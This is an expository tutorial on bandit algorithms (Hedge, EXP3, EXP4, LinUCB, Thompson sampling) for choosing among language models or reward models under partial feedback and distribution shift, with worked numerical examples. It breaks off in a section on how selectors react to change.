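# Choosing among competing policies or reward models when the environment shifts and losses are only partly observed

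## What is being chosen, and what does the system get to see?

Many AI systems have more than one model that could do the same job. A company that answers customers' questions may have contracts for four language models, and a laboratory that trains a chatbot may have four programs for grading its replies. A person or an algorithm must decide how far to rely on each. The decision recurs with every question, the best model this month may do badly next month, and the losses from a poor choice are often unobserved. Online learning, a branch of machine learning, studies such repeated decisions. Its standard framework is the multi-armed bandit, whose name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and learns about a machine only by playing it. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, found more than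 100 papers that combine bandit methods with language models, for uses that include choosing models, prompts and tools.

Call each model on offer a candidate, and call the algorithm that chooses among them the selector.

### The selection loop

The selector keeps a weight on each candidate, a number that expresses how much to rely on it. A run has T rounds. In each round, an input arrives and the selector picks one candidate at random, with probabilities based on the weights. The system acts on that candidate's output and incurs a loss between 0 and 1, which measures how bad it actually was to rely on the candidate this time, whether or not anyone ever observes it. The selector then receives some signal and uses it to adjust the weights before the next round.

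A loss is different from the signal the system receives about it. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund suffers the loss that day, but the company may hear of it a month later or never.

Take a service that sends each prompt to one of four language models, A, B, C and D. Each of them is a policy, meaning a rule that maps an input to an action, in this case a prompt to a reply. The loss is the degree to which the reply fails the user, and the signal is whatever the service manages to collect. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a built-in router of this type. The launch text, which SemiAnalysis' *GPT-5 Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* quotes, gave as training signals the moments when users switch models, their preference rates for responses, and measured correctness. Only measured correctness comes close to a loss. A user who switches models may be unhappy with the reply or merely curious.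 (OpenAI later withdrew the router from free users and $5 subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.)

The best model overall may not give the best reply to every prompt. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compares six models in Nectar, a collection of replies to 183,000 prompts with GPT-4 as judge. The strongest model won 31.9 percent of the time and the weakest 7.3 percent. The exact shares should be treated with some caution, because the models are old and the GPT-4 judge put two versions of GPT-4 in the top two places. Even so, a service that used only the strongest model would have missed a better reply on most prompts.

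The second example is a training run in which the candidates are four reward models, R1 to R4. It needs some background.

### How a reward model trains a policy

A reward model is a model that scores outputs, usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it returns a single number. Its training data are comparisons: people read two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores r to the choices. For a prompt x and replies y₁ and y₂,

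$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reply that scores one point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that chance to 88 percent. Training picks the scores that make the recorded human choices most probable. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both replies changes nothing, and a 7 from R1 need not mean the same thing as a 7 from R2.

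In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the policy towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the policy close to a fixed reference policy, normally the one from which training began. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two policies differ.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best policy π under this penalised objective has a known form: it is proportional to the reference policy's probability times exp(r/β). Solving that for r gives

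$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

In the Bradley–Terry formula the last term cancels, because both replies answer the same prompt. What remains is a training loss in the policy's own probabilities, for a winning reply y_w and a losing reply y_l:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

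Each update makes the winner in each pair more likely and the loser less likely, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly.

The formula works the same whether a person or a program picks the winner and loser. In the second example, the policy writes two replies to each prompt, the selector picks one of the four reward models, that model determines the winner, and DPO trains the policy on the pair. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) used this setup with four reward models, one per batch of prompts. The loss here is 1 if the chosen reward model picks the worse reply and 0 otherwise. This is a simplification, because a developer ultimately cares about the finished policy, and one wrong label may do it little harm.

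### Seeing outputs and seeing losses

The two basic cases in the theory are full information, where the system observes every candidate's loss in every round, and bandit feedback, where it observes only the loss of the candidate it chose.

A router in service gets bandit feedback at best. If it sends a request to model A, someone may grade A's reply, but there are no replies from B, C and D to grade. Querying all four every time would multiply the bill by four, as Taberner-Miller (2026) points out in *ParetoBandit*. Before launch, a developer can afford to collect more feedback. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that starts from full-information data gathered offline and can go on learning from bandit feedback once it is live. In the bounds that Wei and colleagues prove, going from full information to bandit feedback multiplies the regret by the square root of the number of candidates,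 or by two for four models.

The router often gets less than bandit feedback, because users usually do not grade replies. Wei and colleagues treat the reward as unobserved unless someone pays for a judgement, and they note that learning is impossible without any judgements.

The selector in the training run can see more outputs than the router, because all four reward models can score the same two replies. It could therefore have eight scores in every round. Suppose that R1, R2 and R3 prefer the first reply and R4 prefers the second. If the first reply is in fact better, the losses are 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the second is better, they are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The eight scores are the same in both cases, so the selector cannot use them to work out which case it is in. Going with the majority assumes that the reward models err independently, and three models fitted to similar data might easily share a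 bias toward long replies. Seeing every output is therefore not full information. The same applies to the router, which would still have no grades if it paid for all four replies.

The two examples differ in how much an audit reveals, where an audit is a costly check that reveals the true loss or the correct label. If a careful human reader decides which of the two replies is better, that decision determines the losses of all four reward models, because the system already has each model's ranking of the replies. One audit therefore produces a full-information round. In the router, an audit of A's reply reveals only A's loss.

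Between audits, a selector sees only a surrogate score, an observable stand-in for the loss such as a click, a judge model's rating or a training loss. The signal may also be a ranking instead of a number. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026) studies a router whose users only rank replies. Partial monitoring is the general theory of signals that differ from the loss.

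### Three sources of shift

Distribution shift is a change over time in the inputs, the losses, or both. The selector faces shift from three sources, which call for different responses.

A change in the mix of inputs can change which model is better, even if the models themselves stay the same. Suppose model A has an average loss of 0.1 on coding questions and 0.5 on legal ones, while model B has 0.3 and 0.2. If 80 percent of the questions are about coding and the rest are legal, A averages 0.18 and B 0.28, so A is better. If only 20 percent are about coding, A averages 0.42 and B 0.22, so B is better. A selector that uses the prompt's content doesn't need to relearn anything after this shift, because sending coding questions to A and legal ones to B is the best choice under both mixes.

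Changes in the losses themselves are harder to handle, because they make the old rule wrong. A provider can change a model without changing its name. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, list further training, compression to save money, new standing instructions and faults in the serving system as possible causes, and users have no guarantee against any of them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 model endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes on 29 of the endpoints. Their test compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the first piece of its reply, and it can detect a single step of extra training, so many of the 37 changes may have made no difference to users.

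Drops in a deployed model's quality can be hard to detect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent 0.8 percent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour. The early complaints were hard to tell from the ordinary variation in user feedback. In spring 2026, three product changes lowered the quality of the Claude Code programming tool. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither internal use nor internal tests reproduced the problem at first. The provider needed weeks, and a selector that receives only an occasional thumbs-down is unlikely to detect such problems faster.

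User preferences also drift, and Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, list new information, a different population of raters and social influence as reasons. They note that standard DPO weights old and recent comparisons equally. Their experiments simulate the drift, for example by switching from one reward model to another partway through the data, so they do not measure how fast real preferences change.

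The third source of shift occurs only in the training run. As the policy changes, so do the replies that the reward models must score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why this makes the scores less reliable. A reward model learns from replies that the starting policy wrote. It cannot match human judgement on every possible reply, so training fits it to replies like those in its data. As the policy changes, it writes more replies that the reward model scores less accurately, and the scores keep rising while the quality, as people judge it, stalls or declines. Even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy would not fix this, because they do not represent the replies that the current policy writes.

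Collecting new comparisons from the current policy causes a problem that *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls "auto-induced distributional shift". Features that the reward model scores too highly become more common in the policy's replies, features that it scores too low disappear, and the data then lack the examples that would correct the mistake. For a selector, this means that R1 might be the most accurate on clumsy early replies and R3 on polished later ones.

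### Regret, and what to compare with

A total loss of 40 over 100 rounds may be good or bad, depending on what was achievable, so regret compares the selector's loss with that of a benchmark. Here ℓₜ(i) is the loss of candidate i in round t, and iₜ is the candidate the selector picked in that round.

Static regret compares with the best single candidate in hindsight:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i_t) - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i).$$

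Switching regret compares with the best sequence of candidates u₁, …, u_T that changes at most S times:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i_t) - \min_{u \text{ with at most } S \text{ switches}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u_t).$$

When S = 0, switching regret equals static regret. Dynamic regret compares the system with the best candidate in each round. It uses expected losses, so a weak model does not become the benchmark because of one lucky reply.

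Suppose that the four language models have these losses, with a change after round 50.

| Candidate | Loss per round, rounds 1–50 | Loss per round, rounds 51–100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 50 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60 |

A selector that always uses the mediocre candidate C loses 40. No single candidate does better, so its static regret is zero. But using A and then B loses only 10, so the selector's regret against that one-switch sequence is 30, and three quarters of its loss was avoidable. A selector that starts with A, needs ten bad rounds to notice the change, and then moves to B loses 5 + 9 + 4 = 18. Its switching regret is 8, and its static regret is minus 22. A guarantee of low static regret ensures little more than C's performance here, which is why Zhang (2026), in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits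 with Oblivious Adversary*, and others use switching regret, the stronger measure.

The selector that stays with C also has a dynamic regret of 30, because the best candidate changes only once. If A and B instead alternated as the best candidate every round, the dynamic comparison would switch 99 times and dynamic regret would still be 30, while switching regret with S = 1 would fall to 0.3. Whether it is fair to judge the selector by the larger number depends on whether anyone could have foreseen the alternation.

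The losses can also change without changing which candidate is best. If D's loss rose from 0.6 to 0.8 in round 20, a good selector would have no reason to respond. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) therefore counts changes in the best candidate, which can be far less frequent than changes in the losses.

### Environments that react

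The table above assumes that all losses are fixed before round 1. An environment with that property is called an oblivious adversary. Its losses can be arbitrarily bad, but they do not depend on the selector's choices. An adaptive adversary may set each round's losses based on the selector's past choices. "Adversary" here means only that a guarantee has to hold for the worst case.

Regret is much less meaningful when the environment reacts to the selector's choices. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an example. Every candidate has a loss of 0 in round 1. In each later round, every candidate has a loss of 1 if the selector's first pick was A, and 0 otherwise. A selector that starts with A loses 99 over 100 rounds. Its static regret is zero because the other candidates would have done just as badly in each round, even though it would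 have lost nothing by starting with B.

The router's environment is roughly oblivious. A provider's faulty update does not depend on where one service sent its prompts last week, although users who got bad replies may leave or ask differently. The training run is inherently adaptive, because the reward model chosen in round 10 labels a pair, that label changes the policy, and the changed policy generates the pair for round 11.

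## How can candidates be reweighted when only the chosen one's loss is seen?

The standard selectors lower a candidate's weight by a factor that depends on its loss. Many build on Hedge, which needs full information, meaning every candidate's loss in each round. A router in service sees only the chosen candidate's loss, which is called bandit feedback. The usual algorithm for this setting is Hedge with estimated losses. The guarantees for Hedge and its relatives concern static regret and assume an oblivious adversary unless otherwise noted.

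### Hedge, when every loss is visible

Hedge starts with equal weights. After each round it multiplies the weight of candidate i by exp(−η ℓₜ(i)) and then divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again and can serve as the probabilities for the next pick. The number η is the learning rate, which sets how strongly a single loss counts. Because the multiplications accumulate in the exponent, the weights depend only on each candidate's total loss so far, L:

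$$p_t(i) = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(j)}}.$$

At η = 0.1, a candidate that trails the leader by 10 units of loss has 37 percent of the leader's weight. Hedge suits economic forecasting because anyone can compute every forecast's error once the official figure is out. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2025) draws on Hedge's guarantee to combine macroeconomic forecasts.

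The pick has to be random because an adversary can predict every pick of a deterministic selector. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) shows how the adversary can use this to defeat the selector. If the next pick is A, the adversary gives B a loss of 0 and every other candidate a loss of 1. If the next pick is any other candidate, the adversary gives A a loss of 0 and the rest a loss of 1. The selector therefore loses 1 in every round, for a total of T over T rounds. Either A or B has a loss of 0 in each round, so one of them loses at most T/2 in total, and the selector's regret is at least T/2.

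For Hedge, Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, restate a standard bound that holds for every sequence of losses between 0 and 1:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

Setting η = √(8 ln K / T) minimizes the right side, and the bound becomes √(T ln K / 2). With four candidates and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.033 and the regret is at most about 83, or less than 0.01 per round. With 1,000 candidates, it is at most 186. The bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so under full information, adding more candidates raises it slowly.

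The proof tracks the total weight W before normalisation, and *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) gives a version of it. At the start W equals K, because each candidate has weight 1. At the end W is at least as large as the weight of the best candidate, exp(−ηL\*), where L\* is that candidate's total loss. In between, W shrinks whenever the selector does badly: in a round where the selector's expected loss is m, W falls to at most exp(−ηm + η²/8) times its previous value. With L_H for the selector's total expected loss, this gives

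$$e^{-\eta L^*} \le W \le K\, e^{-\eta L_H + \eta^2 T/8}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives the bound. A higher learning rate reduces the first term, ln K/η, which comes from starting without knowing which candidate is best, but increases the second, which comes from reacting to losses that may be noise.

No algorithm can improve on the rate √(T ln K) in the worst case, but Mourtada and Gaïffas found that the schedule for the learning rate matters a great deal in easier cases. A fixed η requires knowing T in advance. If η instead falls over time as 2√(ln K / t), the bound is √(T ln K) for every T at once, or 118 instead of 83 in the example. Suppose the environment does not change, so that the losses are independent draws from one distribution, and the best candidate's average loss is lower than any other's by at least Δ. With the falling rate, the regret then stays below (4 ln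 K + 25)/Δ however long the run lasts. For four candidates and Δ = 0.1 this limit is about 305, which is below the worst-case bound after about 67,000 rounds. With a fixed rate tuned to T, Hedge's regret can keep growing with √T even in this easy case.

### EXP3, when only one loss is visible

Under bandit feedback the selector knows ℓₜ(i) only for the candidate it picked. EXP3, whose full name is "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", fills the gaps with an estimate:

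$$\hat\ell_t(i) = \begin{cases} \ell_t(i)/p_t(i) & \text{if the selector picked } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The selector estimates each candidate's loss by importance weighting: it divides the chosen candidate's loss by the probability of choosing that candidate, and assigns zero to the rest. It then applies the Hedge update to these estimates. If the selector picks a candidate in one round out of five, that candidate's estimate is five times its loss in that round and zero in the other four, so the estimate is correct on average. For a candidate with loss ℓ and selection probability p, the expected estimate is p × (ℓ/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = ℓ. This holds for any probability above zero and requires no assumption about how the losses arise.

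In this example, three candidates have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. The selector picks the third, which has a loss of 0.8. EXP3 estimates that loss as 0.8/0.2 = 4 and multiplies the third weight by exp(−0.4) = 0.67, which reduces it to 0.134. After normalisation, the weights are 0.535, 0.321 and 0.144. The full losses in that round were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The table compares the Hedge update, which uses all three losses, with the EXP3 update after each possible pick.

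| Update | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before the round | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Hedge, using all three losses | 0.507 | 0.298 | 0.195 |
| EXP3 after picking 1 (estimate 0.8) | 0.480 | 0.312 | 0.208 |
| EXP3 after picking 2 (estimate 2) | 0.529 | 0.260 | 0.212 |
| EXP3 after picking 3 (estimate 4) | 0.535 | 0.321 | 0.144 |
| EXP3, average over the three picks | 0.506 | 0.298 | 0.196 |

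On average, EXP3 changes the weights almost exactly as Hedge does, with a small difference because the exponential function is curved. In any single round, though, it changes them much more, and sometimes in the wrong direction. For example, if the selector picks candidate 1, the best of the three, that candidate's weight falls. Losses are never negative, so a pick can only lower the weight of the candidate picked. This usefully keeps shifting probability towards candidates that the selector has not tried lately. The original EXP3 also picked uniformly at random in a share of rounds, but the bound on expected regret does not require this.

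The cost of the estimates is their variance. The third candidate's estimate is 4 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so it has the correct mean of 0.8 but a standard deviation of 1.6. In general the expected square of an estimate is ℓ²/p, which has no upper limit as p approaches zero. The proof survives because what enters it is the average of these squares under the selector's own weights:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_t(i)\,\frac{\ell_t(i)^2}{p_t(i)} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_t(i)^2 \le K.$$

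A candidate that the selector rarely picks has highly variable loss estimates but also little weight, so the probabilities cancel. Each candidate therefore contributes at most 1, and the sum is at most K. Under full information, the same quantity would be the weighted average of the squared losses, which is at most 1, so the factor K comes from seeing only the chosen candidate's loss. The bound becomes ln K/η + ηKT/2, and the best choice of η turns it into √(2TK ln K).

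For four candidates and 10,000 rounds, the EXP3 bound is 333, four times Hedge's 83. A factor of √4 = 2 comes from the missing information. The other factor of 2 comes from a looser inequality, which the proof needs because the loss estimates can be larger than 1. The EXP3 bound also grows much faster with the number of candidates than Hedge's does. With 1,000 candidates, it is 11,754, which is useless over 10,000 rounds because no selector can lose more than 10,000.

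A better algorithm could not reduce this regret much. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show why with an ordinary, unchanging environment in which all K candidates are equally good except one, which is better by √(K/T). Over T rounds, at least one candidate is picked no more than T/K times. With four candidates and 10,000 rounds, that means at most 2,500 picks to detect an advantage of 0.02, when the average of 2,500 all-or-nothing losses has a standard error of 0.01. A selector that often fails to find the better candidate has regret on the order of T × √(K/T) = √(KT). Other weighting schemes reach this rate without the logarithm, so Zhang gives the best achievable static regret as √(KT) up to a constant factor.

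Bandit feedback also rules out some guarantees that are possible with full information, when every candidate's loss is seen. In *Impossible Tuning Made Possible*, Chen, Luo and Wei (2021) built a full-information algorithm whose regret against each candidate scales with that candidate's own squared losses, for all candidates at once. If a good model rarely makes mistakes, the regret against it is far below the worst case. They point out that an earlier lower bound rules out the same guarantee for bandits.

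### Implicit exploration

The bound of 333 applies to the average over many hypothetical runs, but a company has only one run, which can exceed it. *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) points out that EXP3's probability of picking a candidate can shrink exponentially as the candidate's estimated loss grows. The loss estimates can then become enormous, because EXP3 divides the observed loss by that probability. Suppose one of the four candidates in the example has fallen to a probability of 0.001, perhaps through bad luck. If the selector picks it and its loss is 1, the estimate is 1,000, and with the tuned learning rate of 0.0083 the candidate's weight drops to about 1/4,000 of what it was. The selector will probably not try it again in the remaining rounds, even if it is the best of the four.

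The older remedy is explicit exploration, in which the selector makes a fixed share of its picks uniformly at random so that no candidate's probability gets too small. If most of the candidates are poor, these random picks keep adding to the selector's loss long after it has learned that they are poor.

Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, gets the same protection by changing only the estimate. The selector picks exactly as in EXP3 but divides by a slightly larger number:

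$$\tilde\ell_t(i) = \frac{\ell_t(i)}{p_t(i) + \gamma} \quad \text{if the selector picked } i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This is implicit exploration, which *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes as "merely pretending to explore". Neu recommends γ = η/2. No estimate can then exceed 2/η, so one round cannot cut a candidate's weight by more than a factor of e² (about 7.4) before normalisation. The unlucky candidate above would keep a fifth of its weight instead of 1/4,000.

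The estimates are no longer right on average. In the example with three candidates, γ is 0.05, so the third candidate's estimate is 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 instead of 4, and its expected value is 0.64 instead of the true 0.8. The error always makes a candidate look better than it is, and it is largest for candidates with small probabilities. The selector has the least data on those candidates, so the bias has an effect similar to exploration.

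In exchange, the guarantee applies to a single run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most 2√(2TK ln(K/δ)) if the selector uses δ to set its parameters. The best earlier bound of this kind, for EXP3.P, an algorithm with explicit exploration, had a constant of 5.15 instead of 2√2 ≈ 2.83. For four candidates, 10,000 rounds and 95 percent confidence, the newer bound is 1,184 and the earlier one is 2,156. Even the smaller bound allows an average regret of 0.12 per round, so the worst-case theory gives a cautious company little assurance over a run of this length.

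Neu also ran a small simulation with ten candidates and a million rounds. Eight candidates had an average loss of 0.5 and the ninth had 0.4. The tenth had 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, so a selector had to notice late that a poor candidate had become the best. Neu tried each algorithm with learning rates from a hundredth to a hundred times the theoretical value, 50 runs each. EXP3 with implicit exploration did much better than EXP3.P, and after the change it was far less sensitive to the learning rate than plain EXP3. It still picked every candidate roughly √T times, although nothing forced it to. The losses were simulated coin flips, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the benefit would be with language models. (For environments that change, there is also a variant called EXP3.S, which the next section explains.)

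### EXP4, when candidates share actions

EXP3 learns about only one candidate per round, which wastes information if the candidates are policies that often take the same action. Suppose a company wants to find the best of N = 1,000 routing rules, such as "send code to model 1 and everything else to model 2". The rules are the candidates, and the A = 4 models they can send a prompt to are the actions. If a prompt goes to model 2 and the reply is bad, that counts against every rule that would have sent the prompt there.

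EXP4, the version of EXP3 for expert advice, uses this. It keeps a weight q(j) on each policy j, and each round has four steps.

1. Every policy gives its probabilities over the actions, ξⱼ(a). A rule that always names one model gives it probability 1.
2. The selector mixes them, p(a) = Σⱼ q(j) ξⱼ(a), draws an action from p and observes its loss.
3. It estimates the loss of that action as ℓ/p(a) and the loss of every other action as 0.
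4. It charges each policy j the amount ξⱼ(a) ℓ/p(a) for the action a that it took, and updates the weights on the policies as Hedge would.

In an example with three policies weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first and third would send a prompt to model A and the second would send it to model B. The selector therefore sends the prompt to A with probability 0.7. If it does and the loss is 0.8, EXP4 assigns an estimated loss of 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 to both policies that chose A. If EXP3 had picked the third policy, it would have assigned 0.8/0.2 = 4 to that policy alone. EXP4 learns about more policies per round, and its estimates are less noisy because it divides by the probability of the action instead of the probability of the policy.

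The gain appears in the same sum of squares as before. The rules that name a given model have a combined weight equal to that model's probability, so they contribute at most 1, and the total is at most the number of models. EXP4's bound is therefore √(2TA ln N) for N policies, A actions and T rounds, which is 743 with 1,000 policies, 4 actions and 10,000 rounds. EXP3 with each policy as a separate candidate has the useless bound of 11,754 given earlier. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) proved in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that the best achievable rate is √(TA ln(N/A)). For these numbers, that is only about a tenth lower than EXP4's rate, leaving constants aside.

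The bound falls further when the policies agree more. McMahan and Streeter's *Tighter Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Expert Advice* replaces A with a measure of how much the recommendations differ, which never exceeds the smaller of A and N. Plain EXP4 also achieves a bound of this form, according to *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback* (2024). For rules that each name one model, the measure is the number of different models named in the round. If the 1,000 rules only ever disagree about whether to use model A or model B, the bound falls from 743 to 526. The measure is still 1 when all the policies agree, even though there is then nothing to learn. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (2024) uses a finer measure that drops to zero in that case.

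The advantage shrinks when the actions are long texts. When the candidates are language models and each action is a whole reply, there are far more possible replies than models, so the smaller of A and N is N. EXP4 can still credit a second model for a reply that the first one wrote, in proportion to the probability that the second gives to exactly that text. This probability is a product over all the tokens (words or word fragments) in the reply. If the second model gives each token 90 percent of the probability that the first gives it, then over 200 tokens the ratio is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. The observed loss is then useful only for evaluating the model that wrote the reply, the estimate is ℓ/q(j), and EXP4 reduces to EXP3. Near-copies are the exception. At 99.9 percent per token, the ratio over 200 tokens is still 0.82, and *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits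 with Fixed Expert Advice* (Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) shows that in some cases EXP4's regret bound approaches zero as the policies become more alike.

How the designer defines the action therefore matters. In the routing problem, the action is the choice among four models, however long the replies are. In the training run with four reward models, the action is the label "first reply better" or "second reply better", so there are only two actions.

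EXP4's other limit is computation, because it updates a weight for every policy in every round. Suppose that prompts fall into 50 types and the policies are all the ways to assign one of four models to each type. There are 4⁵⁰ policies, about 10³⁰, and no computer can store that many weights. The bound for 10,000 rounds would still be acceptable, at 2,355, because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of policies. A simple alternative in this case is to run a separate copy of EXP3 for each type. This needs 200 weights, and the bound that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove for it is also 2,355.

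### Selectors that use features of the input

With a separate copy of the selector for each prompt type, what is learned about Python questions does not help with JavaScript questions, and real prompts do not fall neatly into 50 types. The alternative is to describe each input by a list of d numbers, x, and to assume a simple relation between x and each model's performance. These numbers might encode the prompt's length, its language and whether it contains code. The literature on these methods uses rewards instead of losses, so r denotes the reward, which is 1 minus the loss.

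LinUCB comes from Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, where the candidates were news articles and the features described visitors and articles. It assumes that the expected reward of candidate a is linear in the features, E[r | x] = xᵀθₐ, with an unknown list of coefficients θₐ for each candidate. It estimates them by ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the coefficients towards zero while data are scarce. The sums run over the rounds in which the selector picked a:

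$$M_a = I + \sum x x^\top, \qquad b_a = \sum r\,x, \qquad \hat\theta_a = M_a^{-1} b_a.$$

For a new input x, LinUCB picks the candidate with the highest value of

$$x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top M_a^{-1} x}.$$

The first term is the predicted reward. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large if the selector has rarely tried candidate a on inputs like x, and α scales this bonus. LinUCB (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound") explores by treating each candidate as if it were about as good as the data still allow.

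If the features only record whether a prompt is about code or law, the formulas need only prompt counts and reward totals. After a model has answered n legal prompts, its predicted reward on the next one is its total reward on them divided by n + 1, and its bonus is α/√(n + 1). Suppose model A has answered 99 legal prompts with a total reward of 50, and model B has answered 3 with a total of 1.8. With α = 1, A scores 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 and B scores 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95. LinUCB sends the next legal prompt to B, although B's predicted reward is lower, because three prompts are too few to rule out that B is better.

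Linear Thompson sampling uses the same regression but explores at random. For each candidate it draws a set of coefficients from a normal distribution around the estimate, and it picks the candidate that looks best under the draw:

$$\tilde\theta_a \sim \mathcal N\big(\hat\theta_a,\; v^2 M_a^{-1}\big), \qquad \text{pick the } a \text{ with the highest } x^\top \tilde\theta_a.$$

The standard deviation of the drawn reward is v√(xᵀMₐ⁻¹x), which is LinUCB's bonus with v in place of α. In the legal example with v = 1, A's draw has mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.10, and B's has mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.50. B's draw is higher about 46 percent of the time, so the selector splits the legal prompts between the two until it has more data.

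Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, proved that the regret of this method grows as d^{3/2}√T or as d√(T ln K), up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the length of a single list of coefficients covering all candidates, so four models with 20 separate coefficients each give d = 80. With few candidates the second expression is smaller, but over 10,000 rounds it is still about 9,400 before constants and the omitted logarithms, which makes the guarantee almost uninformative for a run of that length. However, regret here is measured against the best candidate for each input, which is a more demanding benchmark than the one in EXP3.

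Both methods rely on linearity. Suppose that model A scores 0.9 on short coding prompts and long legal ones, and 0.1 on long coding prompts and short legal ones, and that all four kinds are equally common. A linear formula with one coefficient for length and one for subject cannot express this pattern, and its best fit predicts 0.5 for every prompt. If model B scores 0.6 on everything, the selector will settle on B and score 0.3 less than it could on half of all prompts. More data only reinforce this choice, because the bonus shrinks whether or not the formula is right. Adding a feature for the combination of length and subject would fix this case, but only if the designer thinks of it.

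LinUCB also lacks the protection that random picks give EXP3. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that UCB, the version without features, can have regret proportional to T on certain fixed sequences of losses. Li and colleagues say LinUCB remains valid when the mix of inputs shifts, but a provider's unannounced update to a model changes the coefficients. Mₐ keeps counting old observations at full weight, so a thousand observations of the old model keep the bonus small when the selector should be testing the model again.

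## How can the weights follow a change in the environment?

Exponential weights depend only on each candidate's total loss so far, so a long record of good results can keep a candidate's weight high well after it has become the worse choice. The remedies all make old evidence count for less, but they perform worse than plain exponential weights in periods when nothing changes.

### Why the standard selectors react late

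Suppose Hedge chooses between two candidates, A and B, under full information, with a learning rate η of 0.1. A has a loss of 0 and B a loss of 1 in each of the first 1,000 rounds, and then the losses swap. At the swap, B's weight is e⁻¹⁰⁰ times A's. The gap between their cumulative losses then shrinks by 1 per round, so the weights are equal again only after another 1,000 rounds. A different learning rate would not shorten this delay, because the gap at the swap is 1,000 whatever η is.

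Over the 2,000 rounds, Hedge loses about 1,000.5. Each candidate loses 1,000 in total, so Hedge's static regret is about 0.5, but the sequence "A, then B" loses nothing.

UCB, which picks the candidate with the highest average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, can fail to recover at all after a change. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) gives an example with 10,000 rounds. Two models, A and B, both earn a reward of 0 for 1,250 rounds, so UCB picks each of them 625 times and their scores are tied. Then A's reward rises to 1 and B's to 0.172. If UCB breaks the tie in favour of B, each new reward raises B's average slightly more than the extra pick shrinks its bonus, so B's score stays above A's. UCB never tries A in the remaining 8,750 rounds and forgoes 0.828 in each of them. Picking at random in a fixed share of rounds doesn't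 solve the problem either. Mendelson and Tadmor proved that, with this method, a single change can cause a regret of at least T/8 over T rounds, whatever the share.

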